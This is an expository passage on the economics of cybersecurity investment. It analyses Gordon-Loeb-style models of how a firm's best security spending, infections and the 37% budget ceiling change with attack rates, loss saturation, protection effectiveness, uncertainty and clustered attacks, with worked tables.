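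r·L·|p′(a)|·exp(−r·p(a)) = 1

The new factor, exp(−r·p(a)), is the chance that no attack succeeds. With this factor, stopping one attack helps only if no other attack gets through, which is less likely when there are more attacks.

For the exponential curve p(a) = exp(−ξa), the rule depends only on the expected number of infections, m = r·p(a), and becomes L·ξ·m·exp(−m) = 1. The example firm has L·ξ = 5, which gives two solutions, m = 0.26 and m = 2.54. The first minimises the total cost, while the second is a local maximum. The firm therefore spends nothing until it expects 0.26 attacks a year. Above that rate it invests just enough to keep its expected infections at 0.26, which leaves a 23% chance of losing the $50,000.

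| Attacks per year | Best investment, additive losses | Best investment, saturating losses | Total cost, saturating losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | $0 | $0 | $9,100 |
| 0.5 | $9,200 | $6,600 | $18,000 |
| 1 | $16,100 | $13,500 | $24,900 |
| 5 | $32,200 | $29,600 | $41,000 |
| 10 | $39,100 | $36,500 | $47,900 |
| 12 | $40,900 | $38,400 | $49,800 |
| 13 | $41,700 | $0 | $50,000 |

Between 0.5 and 12 attacks a year, the two columns stay about $2,600 apart, and an observer could hardly tell from the firm's investment which kind of loss it faces. Above 12.3 attacks a year, a firm whose total loss is capped at $50,000 stops investing. At 12.3 attacks, it would have to spend $38,600 on protection, and the remaining risk would bring its total cost to $50,000. Without protection, it would almost certainly lose the same amount. At any higher rate, protection is the more expensive option,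 so the firm gives up, and the chance that a single attack succeeds rises from 2% to 100%. The random arrival of attacks matters little here, because a firm that knew the exact number in advance would still invest at twelve and give up at thirteen.

The earlier proof fails because the benefit of a given level of protection no longer grows in proportion to r. Spending $38,600 prevents about $45,000 of expected loss at four attacks a year, $38,600 at 12.3 attacks and $17,400 at fifty. An additional attack raises the value of the next dollar of protection until the firm expects one infection (a 63% chance of at least one), and lowers it after that.

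The attack rate at which a firm gives up depends heavily on how much it stands to lose, L. If L doubled to $100,000, and the budget allowed it, the firm would keep investing up to about 850 attacks a year instead of 12. If its security spending were half as effective, it would not invest at any attack rate. On the exponential curve, a firm with saturating losses invests only if L·ξ exceeds e, about 2.7, because m·exp(−m) is at most 1/e. A firm with additive losses faces no such condition, since enough attacks will justify protection for any L.

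With additive losses, a compulsory minimum matters only to firms that face few attacks. With saturating losses, it can also lead a heavily attacked firm to spend almost $60,000 when it would otherwise have spent nothing. If the minimum were $20,000, the example firm would keep investing more than that until it faced about 91 attacks a year, because it has to spend the $20,000 anyway and weighs the benefit of further protection only against the additional cost.

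However, firms give up only if their losses saturate almost completely. Suppose $49,000 of the $50,000 is a one-off loss and the other $1,000 is the cost of cleaning the machines and restoring the data after each infection. An unprotected firm would then pay $1,000 for every attack, which is enough to keep it investing at all attack rates. Most firms that suffer repeated infections have some recurring cost of this kind. The loss is entirely one-off when a secret loses all its value once it leaks, or when a single breach would bankrupt the firm.

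It also fits an incurable disease, and the best experimental evidence for giving up comes from research on HIV. Kerwin (2022), in *Scared Straight or Scared to Death?*, models people who decide how much unprotected sex to have when each act carries a risk x of HIV infection. After n acts, the chance of infection is 1 − (1 − x)^n. A higher x makes each further act more dangerous, but it also raises the chance that earlier acts have already caused an infection, in which case further caution achieves nothing. If someone has n exposures that they can no longer avoid, the second effect outweighs the first once x exceeds 1 − exp(−1/n), which is 63% for one exposure and 22% for four. At this threshold, the total chance of infection from those exposures is 63% for every n, the same threshold as in the security model.

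Kerwin tested this in 70 villages in southern Malawi, where people typically greatly overestimated how contagious HIV is. In half the villages, interviewers told people that someone who regularly has unprotected sex with an infected partner has about a 10% chance of infection per year. On average, sexual activity rose slightly, as one would expect after reassuring news, but it fell by nearly half among the tenth of people with the highest initial estimates of the risk. They appear to have concluded that infection was not inevitable and that caution was worthwhile.

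The experiment randomised the information but not people's initial beliefs. The most pessimistic tenth were also almost three years older than the rest, so something other than belief may explain part of their reaction. The model's exact tipping points also depend on people correctly calculating the risk of repeated exposures, which Kerwin's results suggest they do not do. The study does show that exaggerated warnings can cause real people to give up. Security managers may not react the same way to frightening attack statistics, because a firm can often find out whether an intruder is already inside and remove them.

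### Giving up against overwhelming attacks

In the saturating model, each attack remains as easy to stop as before, and the firm gives up because there are too many. Stronger attacks can also make protection itself less effective. Hausken (2006), in *Income, interdependence, and substitution effects affecting incentives for security investment*, treats security as a contest over an asset worth V. If the firm invests a and the attacker's effort is worth T, the firm keeps the share a/(a + T) of the asset and loses the rest. When a unit of defence costs one dollar, the firm's best investment is

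a = √(V·T) − T

as long as T is below V, and zero otherwise. With an asset of $100,000, the firm spends $9,000 against an attack effort of $1,000 and loses a tenth of the asset. Its spending peaks at $25,000, when the attack effort is also $25,000 and the firm loses half. Against an effort of $64,000 it spends only $16,000 and loses 80%, and from $100,000 it stops defending the asset.

The firm in this model withdraws gradually, while the firm with saturating losses stops investing all at once. There is also no lower threshold for investment, because the first dollar of defence against a very weak attack secures most of the asset. Both models cap losses, and the firm in the contest can never lose more than V. Hausken compares the strongest case to an unarmed army facing one with overwhelming firepower, and notes that the law may still compel a firm to invest when it would rather not.

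The attack effort T measures the strength of attacks, not just their number. Ten thousand automated login attempts may require less effort from the attacker than one carefully planned intrusion. Under the contest model, a firm whose attack count rises has a reason to cut spending only if the new attacks are also harder to stop. The model so far takes T as given, but attackers who respond to protection can also cause jumps in investment.

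### Why high vulnerability is a different matter

Gordon and Loeb's best-known case of a firm that rationally leaves itself unprotected depends on vulnerability, not on saturating losses or a high attack rate. It arises with their second family of curves, p(a) = v^(αa + 1). Lelarge plots the best investment for one expected attack with α = 1 and L = 10. If one unit of money is $10,000, the loss is $100,000 and the best investments are as follows.

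| Vulnerability v | Best investment |
| --- | --- |
| 2% | $0 |
| 10% | $3,600 |
| 50% | $17,900 |
| 76% | $26,800 (the maximum) |
| 85% | $19,900 |
| 89% | $3,100 |
| 90% | $0 |

The firm invests only when its vulnerability is between about 3% and 89%. Its investment falls quickly near the upper limit but doesn't jump, because returns diminish throughout and the firm always has a single best investment.

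The upper limit exists because effectiveness falls as v rises. On this curve ξ = α·ln(1/v), which shrinks to zero as v approaches 1. Gordon and Loeb mention another curve, v·exp(−α·(1 − v)·a), where effectiveness is proportional to 1 − v. Both curves therefore assume that protection does little for highly vulnerable firms. That may be true of a secret that hundreds of people already know, but it is less plausible for a computer that is vulnerable only because nobody has installed the updates, where the first hour of work may achieve more than any later one.

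When losses are additive, a rise in the attack rate has the opposite effect to a rise in vulnerability. Going from one attack a year to ten widens the range of vulnerabilities at which the firm invests to between about 0.2% and 99%. A firm with a vulnerability of 95% spends nothing at one attack a year but about $309,000 at ten. Its protection is still inefficient, but it has ten times as much loss to prevent. When losses saturate, however, more attacks make a firm give up.

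The decline at high vulnerability cannot happen if an extra dollar always helps a more vulnerable firm at least as much as a less vulnerable one. Lelarge writes this condition as a limit on the cross-derivative of p, which measures how the effect of the next dollar changes with vulnerability:

∂²p/∂a∂v ≤ 0

The usual assumption that investment never raises p must hold as well.

Gordon and Loeb's first family, v/(αa + 1)^β, meets the condition everywhere. A given investment cuts the infection probability by the same percentage at every vulnerability, so the absolute reduction is larger for a more vulnerable firm. For the second family, the cross-derivative is α·v^(αa)·(1 + (αa + 1)·ln v). At zero investment this is positive for any v above 1/e, or 37%, which violates the condition, and the first dollar reduces the infection probability most for a firm with v = 1/e. Investment nevertheless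 keeps rising with vulnerability until v reaches 76% in the example, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. By then the firm has bought enough protection that the next dollar is still worth more to a more vulnerable firm.

For packages that a firm must buy whole, Lelarge's theorem uses differences instead of derivatives and requires a better package to lower the infection probability by more for the more vulnerable firm. In the second family, a package with αa = 1 squares the infection probability. A firm that starts at 40% drops to 16%, a cut of 24 percentage points, while a firm that starts at 95% drops only to about 90%, a cut of less than five points. At the same price, the first firm may well buy the package and the second refuse it. Lelarge concludes that vendors should set prices in the range where more vulnerable customers are also more willing to buy.

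## How infections and spending change as attacks increase

When losses are additive, a firm that faces more attacks never chooses weaker protection, but its number of infections can still rise or fall. If attacks double, infections stay the same if the infection probability halves, but rise by a third if it falls by only a third.

### The price of a 1% cut

The outcome depends on what it costs to cut the infection probability by another 1%, and on how that price changes as the firm buys more protection. At the best response I the last dollar saves exactly one dollar, so r·L·|p′(I)| = 1. Rearranging this gives the loss that the firm still expects after investing:

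r·L·p*(r) = p(I)/|p′(I)|

One more dollar of security spending lowers the infection probability p by |p′|, which is a fraction |p′|/p of its current value. Lowering p by 1% therefore costs about 0.01·p/|p′| dollars, one hundredth of the right-hand side. The firm stops adding to its spending when a further 1% cut would cost as much as 1% of its remaining expected loss.

The example firm on the exponential curve loses $50,000 per infection, and its security spending has an effectiveness of 0.1 per $1,000. Cutting its expected infections by 1% therefore costs about $100, however much it has already spent. The firm keeps spending until its remaining expected loss falls to $10,000, where a 1% cut saves $100. That loss equals 0.2 infections a year, whether the firm faces one attack a year or a hundred.

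If p(a) is log-convex, cutting the infection probability by another 1% never gets cheaper as spending grows. More attacks lead to more spending, so the next 1% cut costs at least as much as before. The remaining expected loss and the number of infections therefore cannot fall as attacks increase.

An elasticity shows how strong the effect is. The elasticity of p*(r) is the percentage change in the infection probability when attacks rise by 1%. By the chain rule, the slope of p*(r) is p′(I)·I′(r), and the formula derived earlier for the slope of the best response is I′(r) = −p′(I)/(r·p″(I)). Multiplying the two and scaling by r/p gives

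r·p*′(r)/p*(r) = −(p′)²/(p·p″)

with p and its derivatives taken at I(r). Log-convexity requires p·p″ to be at least (p′)², so the elasticity lies between −1 and 0. One percent more attacks lower the infection probability by at most 1%. The elasticity of expected infections, r·p*(r), is one plus this number, so it lies between 0 and 1.

Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, measure log-convexity by

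γ = p·p″/(p′)² − 1

which is zero or more wherever p is log-convex. The elasticity of p*(r) is then −1/(1 + γ). They calculate that γ is zero for the exponential curve and 1/β for Gordon and Loeb's first family, v/(αa + 1)^β. Since γ is constant along each of these curves, a given percentage rise in attacks has the same percentage effect at ten attacks a year as at a thousand.

These results apply only between the investment threshold and the budget limit. Outside that range, spending does not change with the attack rate, and infections rise in proportion to attacks. The results also do not apply to a firm that must buy whole packages. The firm that chose between a standard and a premium package expects almost 0.5 infections a year just below its threshold of one attack a year, and 0.1 just above it. Expected infections then rise to 0.75 at 7.5 attacks a year and drop to 0.15 when the firm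 upgrades.

### Three protection curves

The next table gives the example firm's expected infections on different curves. All the curves have an initial infection probability of 100% and the same initial slope, so they have the same threshold of 0.2 attacks a year. The table leaves out the budget limit.

| Attacks per year | 1/(1 + 0.1a) | Exponential, exp(−0.1a) | (1 − a/20)² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
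| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.004 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 0.2 | 0.0004 |

On the exponential curve, La derives p*(r) = 1/(r·L·ξ), so the firm expects 1/(L·ξ) infections a year at any attack rate between the threshold and the budget limit, whatever its initial vulnerability. If only 20% of attacks would succeed without protection, instead of all of them, the threshold would rise from 0.2 attacks a year to one. Above that threshold, the firm would spend about $16,100 less and still expect 0.2 infections a year. If all attacks would succeed without protection and the budget is limited to $80,000, expected infections start to rise at about 596 attacks a year and reach 0.34 at a thousand.

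On the curve 1/(1 + 0.1a), the first family with β = 1, cutting the infection probability by 1% costs $100 plus $1 for every $100 the firm has already spent. The firm's remaining expected loss is therefore always $10,000 more than its investment. At ten attacks a year, it spends $60,700 and still expects to lose $70,700. Its infection probability is inversely proportional to the square root of the attack rate, so a hundredfold rise in attacks brings ten times as many infections, compared with 4.6 times as many when β = 2.

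La mentions that the infection probability could fall even more slowly, as an inverse power of the logarithm of the attack rate. In the simplest case, where the probability is inversely proportional to the logarithm, going from 100 to 10,000 attacks would roughly halve the infection probability and multiply infections by about fifty.

The infection probability (1 − a/20)², where a is security spending in thousands of dollars, is convex but not log-convex. Spending $20,000 removes the risk entirely, and cutting the probability by a further 1% costs less as spending approaches that sum. The elasticity of the infection probability with respect to the attack rate is −2, so each doubling of attacks cuts the probability to a quarter and the number of infections to a half. The firm spends $16,000 at one attack a year and $19,600 at ten. This curve could describe a threat that the firm can shut out,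 for instance by taking a vulnerable machine off the internet. It describes attacks that exploit flaws nobody has found yet poorly, because no known sum would remove them.

### What "effective" security means in La's model

La uses the same distinction to study networks, where agents with more neighbours face more attacks. La assumes that p*(r) is proportional to r^(−χ), so χ is the size of the elasticity. When χ is above 1, heavily attacked agents suffer fewer infections than lightly attacked ones, and La calls the security measures effective. When χ is below 1, they suffer more infections despite spending more, and La calls the measures ineffective.

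These labels are easy to confuse with the effectiveness ξ, but a firm can be in La's ineffective case even if its tools are very good, or in the effective case even if they are poor. This is because χ depends on whether the percentage cuts shrink or grow with spending, not on how large they are. On the exponential curve, χ equals 1 for every value of ξ, so doubling ξ halves the number of infections but leaves χ unchanged.

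The effective case cannot occur if p(a) is log-convex, as in the result by Baryshnikov that La cites, because χ then cannot exceed 1. La's formal assumption of strict convexity is weaker and allows the effective case, but none of La's simulations includes it. They all use a version of the first family, for which χ = β/(β + 1). Raising β from 1 to 9 raises χ from 0.5 to 0.9, but χ stays below 1 however large β is. The claim that the most heavily attacked agents may end up with the fewest infections therefore depends on each additional unit of spending reducing the infection probability by a larger percentage than the last, and La gives no example of a real security measure that does this.

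### Spending as a share of the expected loss

Security budgets are easier to compare across firms when expressed as a share of the loss each firm would expect without protection, r·L·v. On the exponential curve, this share rises and then falls as the attack rate increases.

| Attacks per year | Expected loss without protection | Best investment | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | $10,000 | $0 | 0% |
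| 0.54 | $27,200 | $10,000 | 37% |
| 1 | $50,000 | $16,100 | 32% |
| 10 | $500,000 | $39,100 | 7.8% |
| 100 | $5,000,000 | $62,100 | 1.2% |

The expected loss without protection grows in proportion to attacks, but investment grows only with their logarithm, so investment must eventually shrink as a share of that loss. The share peaks at 37%, or 1/e, which is the most that any log-convex curve can justify, by the tangent argument that Lelarge used. A firm reaches this peak only if every dollar it invests cuts its remaining expected loss by the same percentage and it spends exactly as much as it still expects to lose. At 0.54 attacks a year, the example firm spends $10,000 and expects to lose another $10,000.

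The tangent argument assumes that p(a) has a slope everywhere. Lelarge also covers curves with kinks, which matter because a firm that works through a list of separate security measures gets a kink each time it moves to the next one. Lelarge draws the line that would be tangent to the curve of the logarithm of the expected loss at the best investment, and supposes that the curve dips below this line at some other investment. By convexity, the curve must then lie below the line all the way back to the best investment, with a gap at least proportional to the distance from it. But near the best investment the gap can grow only with the square of the distance, or a slightly different investment would be cheaper. The gap cannot meet both conditions very close to the best investment, so the curve cannot dip below the line.

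Baryshnikov derived the bound independently in *IT Security Investment and Gordon-Loeb's 1/e Rule* (2012). The argument goes from log-convexity to 1/e using Lyapunov's convexity theorem, according to a conference report on the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, *Workshop on the Economics of Information Security 2012* (2012). The theorem applies to collections that can be divided as finely as one likes. If every part has two measurable quantities, the pairs of totals obtained by choosing some of the parts form a convex set. Suppose the parts are small security measures, and the two quantities are each measure's cost and how much it lowers the logarithm of the infection probability p. The largest reduction possible within a budget then grows more and more slowly as the budget increases, which makes p log-convex. Like Lelarge's argument about independent measures, this requires the effects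 of different measures to multiply.

Log-convexity is sufficient for the 37% rule but not necessary, although *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction* (Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues, 2021) describes it as necessary. The curve 1/(1 + 0.1a) − 0.05, which is the β = 1 curve from above lowered by five percentage points, is a counterexample. It stops being log-convex once spending passes $90,000, yet the best investment never exceeds 26% of the expected loss. Beyond $90,000, each extra dollar cuts the remaining infection probability by a growing percentage, but by then the firm faces so many attacks that its spending is a small share of what it could lose.

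### A ceiling, not a target

*Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (Maryland Smith Research, 2026) reports that Gordon, Loeb and Zhou still recommend the 37% figure now that AI has increased the number and size of attacks. They advise budgets that generally do not exceed 37% of the expected loss. This upper limit is sound if protection is log-convex, but using it to set the budget would be very expensive, and more so as attacks increase. At a hundred attacks a year, 37% of the example firm's expected loss is $1.84 million. The firm's best investment is only $62,100, which leaves $10,000 of expected losses, for a total cost of about $72,000.

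The worked example in *Investing in Cybersecurity* also stays well below the ceiling. A fictional manufacturer has information sets worth between $20 million and $100 million, with vulnerabilities from 20% to 80%, and buys protection in steps of $1 million as long as each step pays for itself. The best investments are between about 4% and 25% of the expected loss. Two information sets worth $100 million each receive $4 million, which is a fifth of the expected loss for the one with a vulnerability of 20% and a fifteenth for the one with a vulnerability of 60%.

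The 37% ceiling applies to what a firm would choose freely. If the law required the example firm to spend at least $20,000, it would spend 80% of its expected loss at half an attack a year. Spending can also exceed 37% of expected loss when there are set-up costs or when attackers respond to protection. Ebel and Mitra find that a firm facing such attackers should generally spend substantially more than Gordon and Loeb's model implies.

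The ceiling limits yearly costs, but many security purchases last longer than a year. Krutilla and colleagues model a firm that builds up a stock of software, equipment and trained staff, which loses value over time. In their model, the 37% limit applies to the yearly cost of owning these assets, meaning depreciation plus the return the money could have earned elsewhere. If that cost is 13% of the assets' value, a firm that expects to lose $100,000 a year without protection can own up to $284,000 of them. If it is 53%, the maximum is about $70,000. A firm that compared the purchase price of a new system with 37% of one year's expected loss would therefore reject worthwhile investments.

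### Curves that break the ceiling

*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) links the 37% rule directly to diminishing returns, but Willemson's curves v·(1 − a/b)^k show that diminishing returns don't guarantee the rule. Diminishing returns guarantee only that a firm should spend less than its whole expected loss, which Gordon and Loeb proved for all curves that meet their conditions. The paper does acknowledge that the rule can fail outside Lelarge's assumptions.

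Willemson met all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions only for shares of up to 50%. Higher shares need values of k between 1 and 2. For these values, the second derivative of p grows without limit as spending approaches b, then drops to zero. Willemson therefore no longer required this derivative to be continuous, and argued that the requirement was stricter than necessary because diminishing returns depend only on the derivative's sign.

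Willemson could have kept the condition. The second derivative is discontinuous only at b, and in the critical case the best investment is b/k, which is below b. A smooth tail that starts between b/k and b, like the one Willemson used for the lower shares, removes the discontinuity without changing the best investment. With k = 1.1, the resulting curve meets all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions and still justifies spending 79% of the expected loss. Baryshnikov's simpler counterexample, as Light Blue Touchpaper describes it, is a slightly smoothed straight line, for which the best investment can come arbitrarily close to the whole expected loss.

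The curves that break the ceiling are closely related to those on which infections fall. For Willemson's curves the size of the elasticity, ε, is k/(k − 1), and for Gordon and Loeb's first family it is β/(β + 1). In both cases the highest share that a firm should ever spend is

ε^(1/(1 − ε))

which approaches 1/e as ε approaches 1.

| Curve | Elasticity ε | Infections after a hundredfold rise in attacks | Highest share |
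| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| v/(αa + 1) | 0.5 | Ten times as many | 25% |
| v/(αa + 1)² | 0.67 | 4.6 times as many | 30% |
| v·exp(−ξa) | 1 | Unchanged | 37% |
| v·(1 − a/b)³ | 1.5 | A tenth | 44% |
| v·(1 − a/b)² | 2 | A hundredth | 50% |
| v·(1 − a/b)^1.1 | 11 | Almost none | 79% |

Within these families, a firm should spend more than 37% only if its protection is the kind for which infections fall as attacks increase. Anyone who argues for spending more than 37% is therefore also predicting that the firm will have fewer infections when attacks become more common.

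### When protection becomes less effective

So far only the attack rate has changed. Tools can also get worse, for example when attackers learn to evade a widely used product. On the exponential curve with an initial infection probability of 100%, the slope of the best investment with respect to effectiveness is

∂I/∂ξ = [1 − ln(r·L·ξ)]/ξ²

The slope is zero at the turning point, where r·L·ξ equals e. If tools become slightly weaker, a firm above that point spends more, because it needs more of them to keep its losses down, while a firm below it spends less, because protection is worth less. For the example firm, the turning point is 0.54 attacks a year, which is also where its spending share peaks. The two coincide because the share, ln(r·L·ξ)/(r·L·ξ), depends on attacks and effectiveness only through their product.

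A large change can have a different effect. Halving effectiveness raises spending only if r·L·ξ starts above 4, which for the example firm means more than 0.8 attacks a year. The next table shows what happens to this firm at ten attacks a year as its tools get worse, again without a budget limit.

| Effectiveness ξ, per $1,000 | Best investment | Expected infections | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
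| 0.2 | $23,000 | 0.1 | $28,000 |
| 0.1 | $39,100 | 0.2 | $49,100 |
| 0.05 | $64,400 | 0.4 | $84,400 |
| 0.02 | $115,100 | 1 | $165,100 |
| 0.0054 | $183,900 | 3.7 | $367,900 |
| 0.003 | $135,200 | 6.7 | $468,500 |
| 0.002 | $0 | 10 | $500,000 |

The firm spends the most, 37% of its expected loss, when $1,000 of protection cuts the infection probability by only about half a percent. Infections rise with each row of the table, so higher spending does not make up for less effective protection.

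Krutilla and colleagues find the same reversal with the first family, where α and β together determine how productive spending is. With β = 2, and with α and money measured in matching units, they raise α from 0.75 to 1.25. If protection lasts for only one period, better tools raise the best investment from 19% to 28% of the expected yearly loss. If the firm owns long-lived assets that cost it 13% of their value a year, the same improvement lowers the best stock of assets from 168% to 134% of that loss. Cheap ownership has already led this firm to buy a great deal of protection, so better tools mainly allow it to own less. (A footnote in the paper prints the condition for α the wrong way round, but these figures are correct.)

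A security budget can therefore rise because attacks have become more common, or because tools have become better or worse. The number of infections helps to distinguish these causes. On the exponential curve, between the threshold and the budget limit, the number of infections stays the same when attacks increase, falls when tools improve and rises when tools get worse.

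## Uncertain and changing attack rates

The calculations so far assumed that the firm knows its attack rate. A real firm has to estimate it, and the estimate may be far off, because a quiet year can follow a busy one and several attacks can arrive in the same week. In some cases the firm needs only the average rate, but in others it can save money by learning more or by adjusting its protection during the year.

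### When the average is enough

Suppose the example firm, which loses $50,000 per infection and has the exponential protection curve, will face either 1 attack or 19 this year, with equal chance. It must choose its investment before it finds out which. Its expected cost is

½·(1·L·p(a) + a) + ½·(19·L·p(a) + a) = 10·L·p(a) + a

which is exactly the cost of facing ten attacks for certain. The firm therefore spends $39,100, as it would if it knew that ten attacks were coming. The same holds for any distribution of r, since each attack adds L·p(a) to the expected loss however many others there are. Neither the spread of r nor the timing of attacks within the year affects the decision.

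The size of the loss can be uncertain too. Callegaro and colleagues show that only the average loss per breach matters in their model, provided that losses are unrelated to the attack rate. If an infection cost the example firm $25,000 in the quiet year and $75,000 in the busy one, the average loss would still be $50,000, but most infections would happen in the busy year, when each one costs more. The firm would have to base its spending on the average of r·L, which is $725,000 instead of $500,000, and would spend $42,800.

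When losses saturate, the average attack rate is not enough to determine how much to invest. A firm facing a $50,000 loss that can occur only once spends $36,500 on security if it expects ten attacks a year. If the rate is instead equally likely to be 1 or 19, the average is still ten, but the firm does best to spend nothing. Its expected cost without protection is $40,800, because it has a 37% chance of escaping harm in a year with the lower rate. The best positive investment, $31,700, would raise the expected total cost to $46,500.

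Risk aversion also makes the spread of r matter. *Self-protection and self-insurance for general risk models via a BSDE approach* (2025) models an agent with exponential utility, a standard way to represent constant risk aversion, who can adjust its efforts over time to make losses rarer and smaller. In the simpler case of a single decision and additive losses, uncertainty about r leads such an agent to spend more, because protection also narrows the gap between good and bad years. The increase can be small. If the example firm's utility were −exp(−w/100), with wealth w in thousands of dollars, it would spend $41,700 when the rate is known to be ten and $42,500 when it could be either 1 or 19.

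### What it is worth to know the rate

A risk-neutral firm that cannot learn r before it invests loses nothing by using the average. It would still pay to find out.

| | 1 attack | 19 attacks | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investment, rate unknown | $39,100 | $39,100 | $39,100 |
| Total cost, rate unknown | $40,100 | $58,100 | $49,100 |
| Investment, rate known | $16,100 | $45,500 | $30,800 |
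| Total cost, rate known | $26,100 | $55,500 | $40,800 |

Knowing the attack rate in advance is worth about $8,300 a year. Most of this comes from quiet years, when the informed firm avoids spending $23,000 on unnecessary protection. The informed and uninformed firms both average 0.2 expected infections a year, so the entire gain comes from lower spending.

Knowing the attack rate r has value because the minimised cost is concave in r, so it rises more and more slowly. For any fixed investment, total cost is a straight line in r. A firm that knows r can choose the investment with the lowest line at each attack rate, so its cost follows the lower edge of these lines, which can only bend downwards. The average of the minimised costs at 1 and 19 attacks is therefore below the minimised cost at 10. The argument does not require p(a) to be convex, so it also applies to a firm that buys security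 in whole packages, although the information is worthless if the firm would buy the same package either way.

On the exponential curve, as long as every possible rate lies between the threshold and the budget limit, the value of knowing r is

[ln(average of r) − average of ln(r)]/ξ

The value of knowing the attack rate does not depend on the loss L. A larger loss raises the best investment by the same amount at every attack rate, so the investment error from not knowing the rate stays the same. The value does depend heavily on how far apart the possible rates are. If the firm faced 8 or 12 attacks instead of 1 or 19, knowing which would be worth only about $200.

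A firm may also be able to learn by waiting. Chronopoulos, Panaousis and Grossklags (2018), in *An Options Approach to Cybersecurity Investment*, describe a proposal by Gordon and colleagues that firms spend part of the security budget at once and hold back the rest until a breach occurs. Gordon and colleagues later added that sharing information between firms reduces uncertainty and so may lead them to invest earlier. Chronopoulos and colleagues object that neither version included a formal model or derived the best time to invest.

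The example firm could start with the $16,100 of security that it needs even in a quiet year and add more once it knows that the year is busy. If it pays the full yearly price for whatever it adds, this beats spending $39,100 at the outset as long as the firm learns the rate within about 34 days. In a single month, it has a 79% chance of seeing at least one attack in a busy year and an 8% chance in a quiet one, so a month of records would give it substantial but not conclusive evidence of the rate. Waiting with no protection at all is much worse. The firm would expect to lose almost $1,400 a day, and within a week these losses would outweigh the benefit of knowing the rate.

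### Protection that lasts and wears out

Waiting is an option only because protection, once bought, is hard to turn back into money. Much of it also lasts for years, so a purchase made for this year's attacks still helps against next year's. Krutilla and colleagues work out what this does to the best investment when the attack rate is constant. Their firm's yearly cost of owning a dollar of protective assets is the return forgone, i, plus depreciation, δ, so it should stop adding to its stock H when

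r·L·|p′(H)| = i + δ

The static model is the special case in which i + δ equals 1, for example when everything the firm buys is worthless after a year. Krutilla and colleagues consider values between 0.13 and 0.53 typical, based on returns of 3% to 20% and on how often firms replace computer equipment, which is every three to five years at large firms and sometimes only after ten at small ones. They call the range illustrative because nobody has measured how fast security software and staff skills lose their value.

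With ten attacks a year, the example firm would choose the following stocks, if the exponential curve now applies to the assets it owns.

| i + δ | Assets owned | Yearly cost of owning them | Expected infections a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $39,100 | $39,100 | 0.2 |
| 0.53 | $45,500 | $24,100 | 0.11 |
| 0.13 | $59,500 | $7,700 | 0.026 |

Durable protection is cheaper per year, so the firm owns more of it and suffers fewer infections. The minimum attack rate that justifies investment is proportional to i + δ. When i + δ is 0.13, the threshold is one attack every 38 years, compared with one every five years in the static model.

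Faster depreciation always reduces the stock of protection that a firm wants to own, but the yearly cost of that stock can rise or fall. In one of Krutilla and colleagues' examples, with Gordon and Loeb's first family of curves and β = 2, the yearly cost rises from 19% to 29% of the expected loss without protection as i + δ goes from 0.13 to 0.53, then falls to 26% at 1. The cost rises at first because the firm pays to replace what wears out, and falls later because the firm gives up some protection. The share of losses that the firm avoids is 84%, 59% and 37% at these three values of i + δ.

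In this model the firm buys its whole stock on the first day and afterwards only replaces what it loses, because the attack rate never changes.

### Attacks that arrive in clusters

The usual model of random arrivals is the Poisson process, in which attacks come at a constant average rate and an attack yesterday does not change the chance of one today. In a Hawkes process, each attack temporarily raises the rate of further attacks, for example when criminals share a working method or malware spreads from one victim to the next.

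Callegaro and colleagues use a Hawkes process in their extension of Gordon and Loeb's model. If the attack rate starts at its base level r₀, it is at time t

r(t) = r₀ + j·Σ exp(−κ·(t − τ))

where the sum covers every past attack and τ is the time at which it occurred. Each attack adds j to the rate, and this addition fades at the rate κ. They set the base rate at 27 attacks a year, with j = 9 and κ = 15, so the first attack raises the rate from 27 to 36 and half of the increase is gone after 17 days.

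An attack directly triggers j/κ = 0.6 others on average. Those trigger 0.36 more, and so on, for a total of 1.5. Each attack that arises by itself therefore leads to an average cluster of 2.5 attacks, counting itself, so the long-run rate is 27 × 2.5 = 67.5 a year. The first year has only about 61 because it starts with no earlier attacks to trigger new ones. If j/κ reached 1, clusters would keep growing and the rate would have no stable average.

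Boumezoued, Cherkaoui and Hillairet (2023), in *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation*, looked for such clusters in Hackmageddon, a public database of notable attacks worldwide. They fitted the process to the 2,528 attacks recorded in 2021 and found that each attack appeared to trigger 0.61 others on average. But attacks can also cluster because they share a cause, such as the publication of a new software flaw. When the researchers let each serious flaw in the US National Vulnerability Database raise the attack rate too, the figure fell to 0.36. In a test on simulated attacks where the true figure was 0.71, a model that ignored outside causes estimated 1.04, which would mean that attacks multiply without limit.

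The long-run average was about 6.9 attacks a day in each of these versions. A firm that makes a single decision about additive losses can therefore ignore why attacks cluster. The cause matters more to a firm that adjusts its protection, because published flaws may give it a warning before the first attack.

### Adjusting investment as attacks arrive

The firm in Callegaro and colleagues' model can change its spending at any moment. Let a(t) be the rate at which it spends, in thousands of dollars a year, and H(t) its stock of protection. The stock grows with spending and loses value at a rate δ of 20% a year:

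dH/dt = a(t) − δ·H(t)

An attack at time t succeeds with probability p(H(t)), where p is Gordon and Loeb's first family with β = 1. Attacks raise the rate of further attacks whether or not they succeed, so protection reduces infections but not attacks. The firm chooses its spending to maximise the expected value of

∫ [(v − p(H))·L·r − a − (g/2)·a²] dt + √H(T)

over a year that ends at time T. The first term in the brackets is the loss that protection avoids, and the second is the money spent. The third is a penalty for spending fast, which stands for the difficulty of installing systems and training staff in a hurry. With g = 0.05, a firm that spends at a rate of $20,000 a year pays $2 for its last dollar of protection. The final term gives some value to the protection left at the end of the year.

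The best spending rate depends on the marginal value of protection, the amount M by which one more dollar of stock would raise the expected net benefit over the rest of the year:

a(t) = (M − 1)/g if M is above 1, and zero otherwise

As in the static model, the firm spends nothing while M, the value of another dollar of protection, is below $1. When M is above $1, the firm spends at the rate where the last dollar costs M, including the penalty, so it spends faster when M is higher. If M is $3, it spends at a rate of $40,000 a year. M is higher when attacks are frequent and lower when the firm already has a lot of protection or the year is nearly over.

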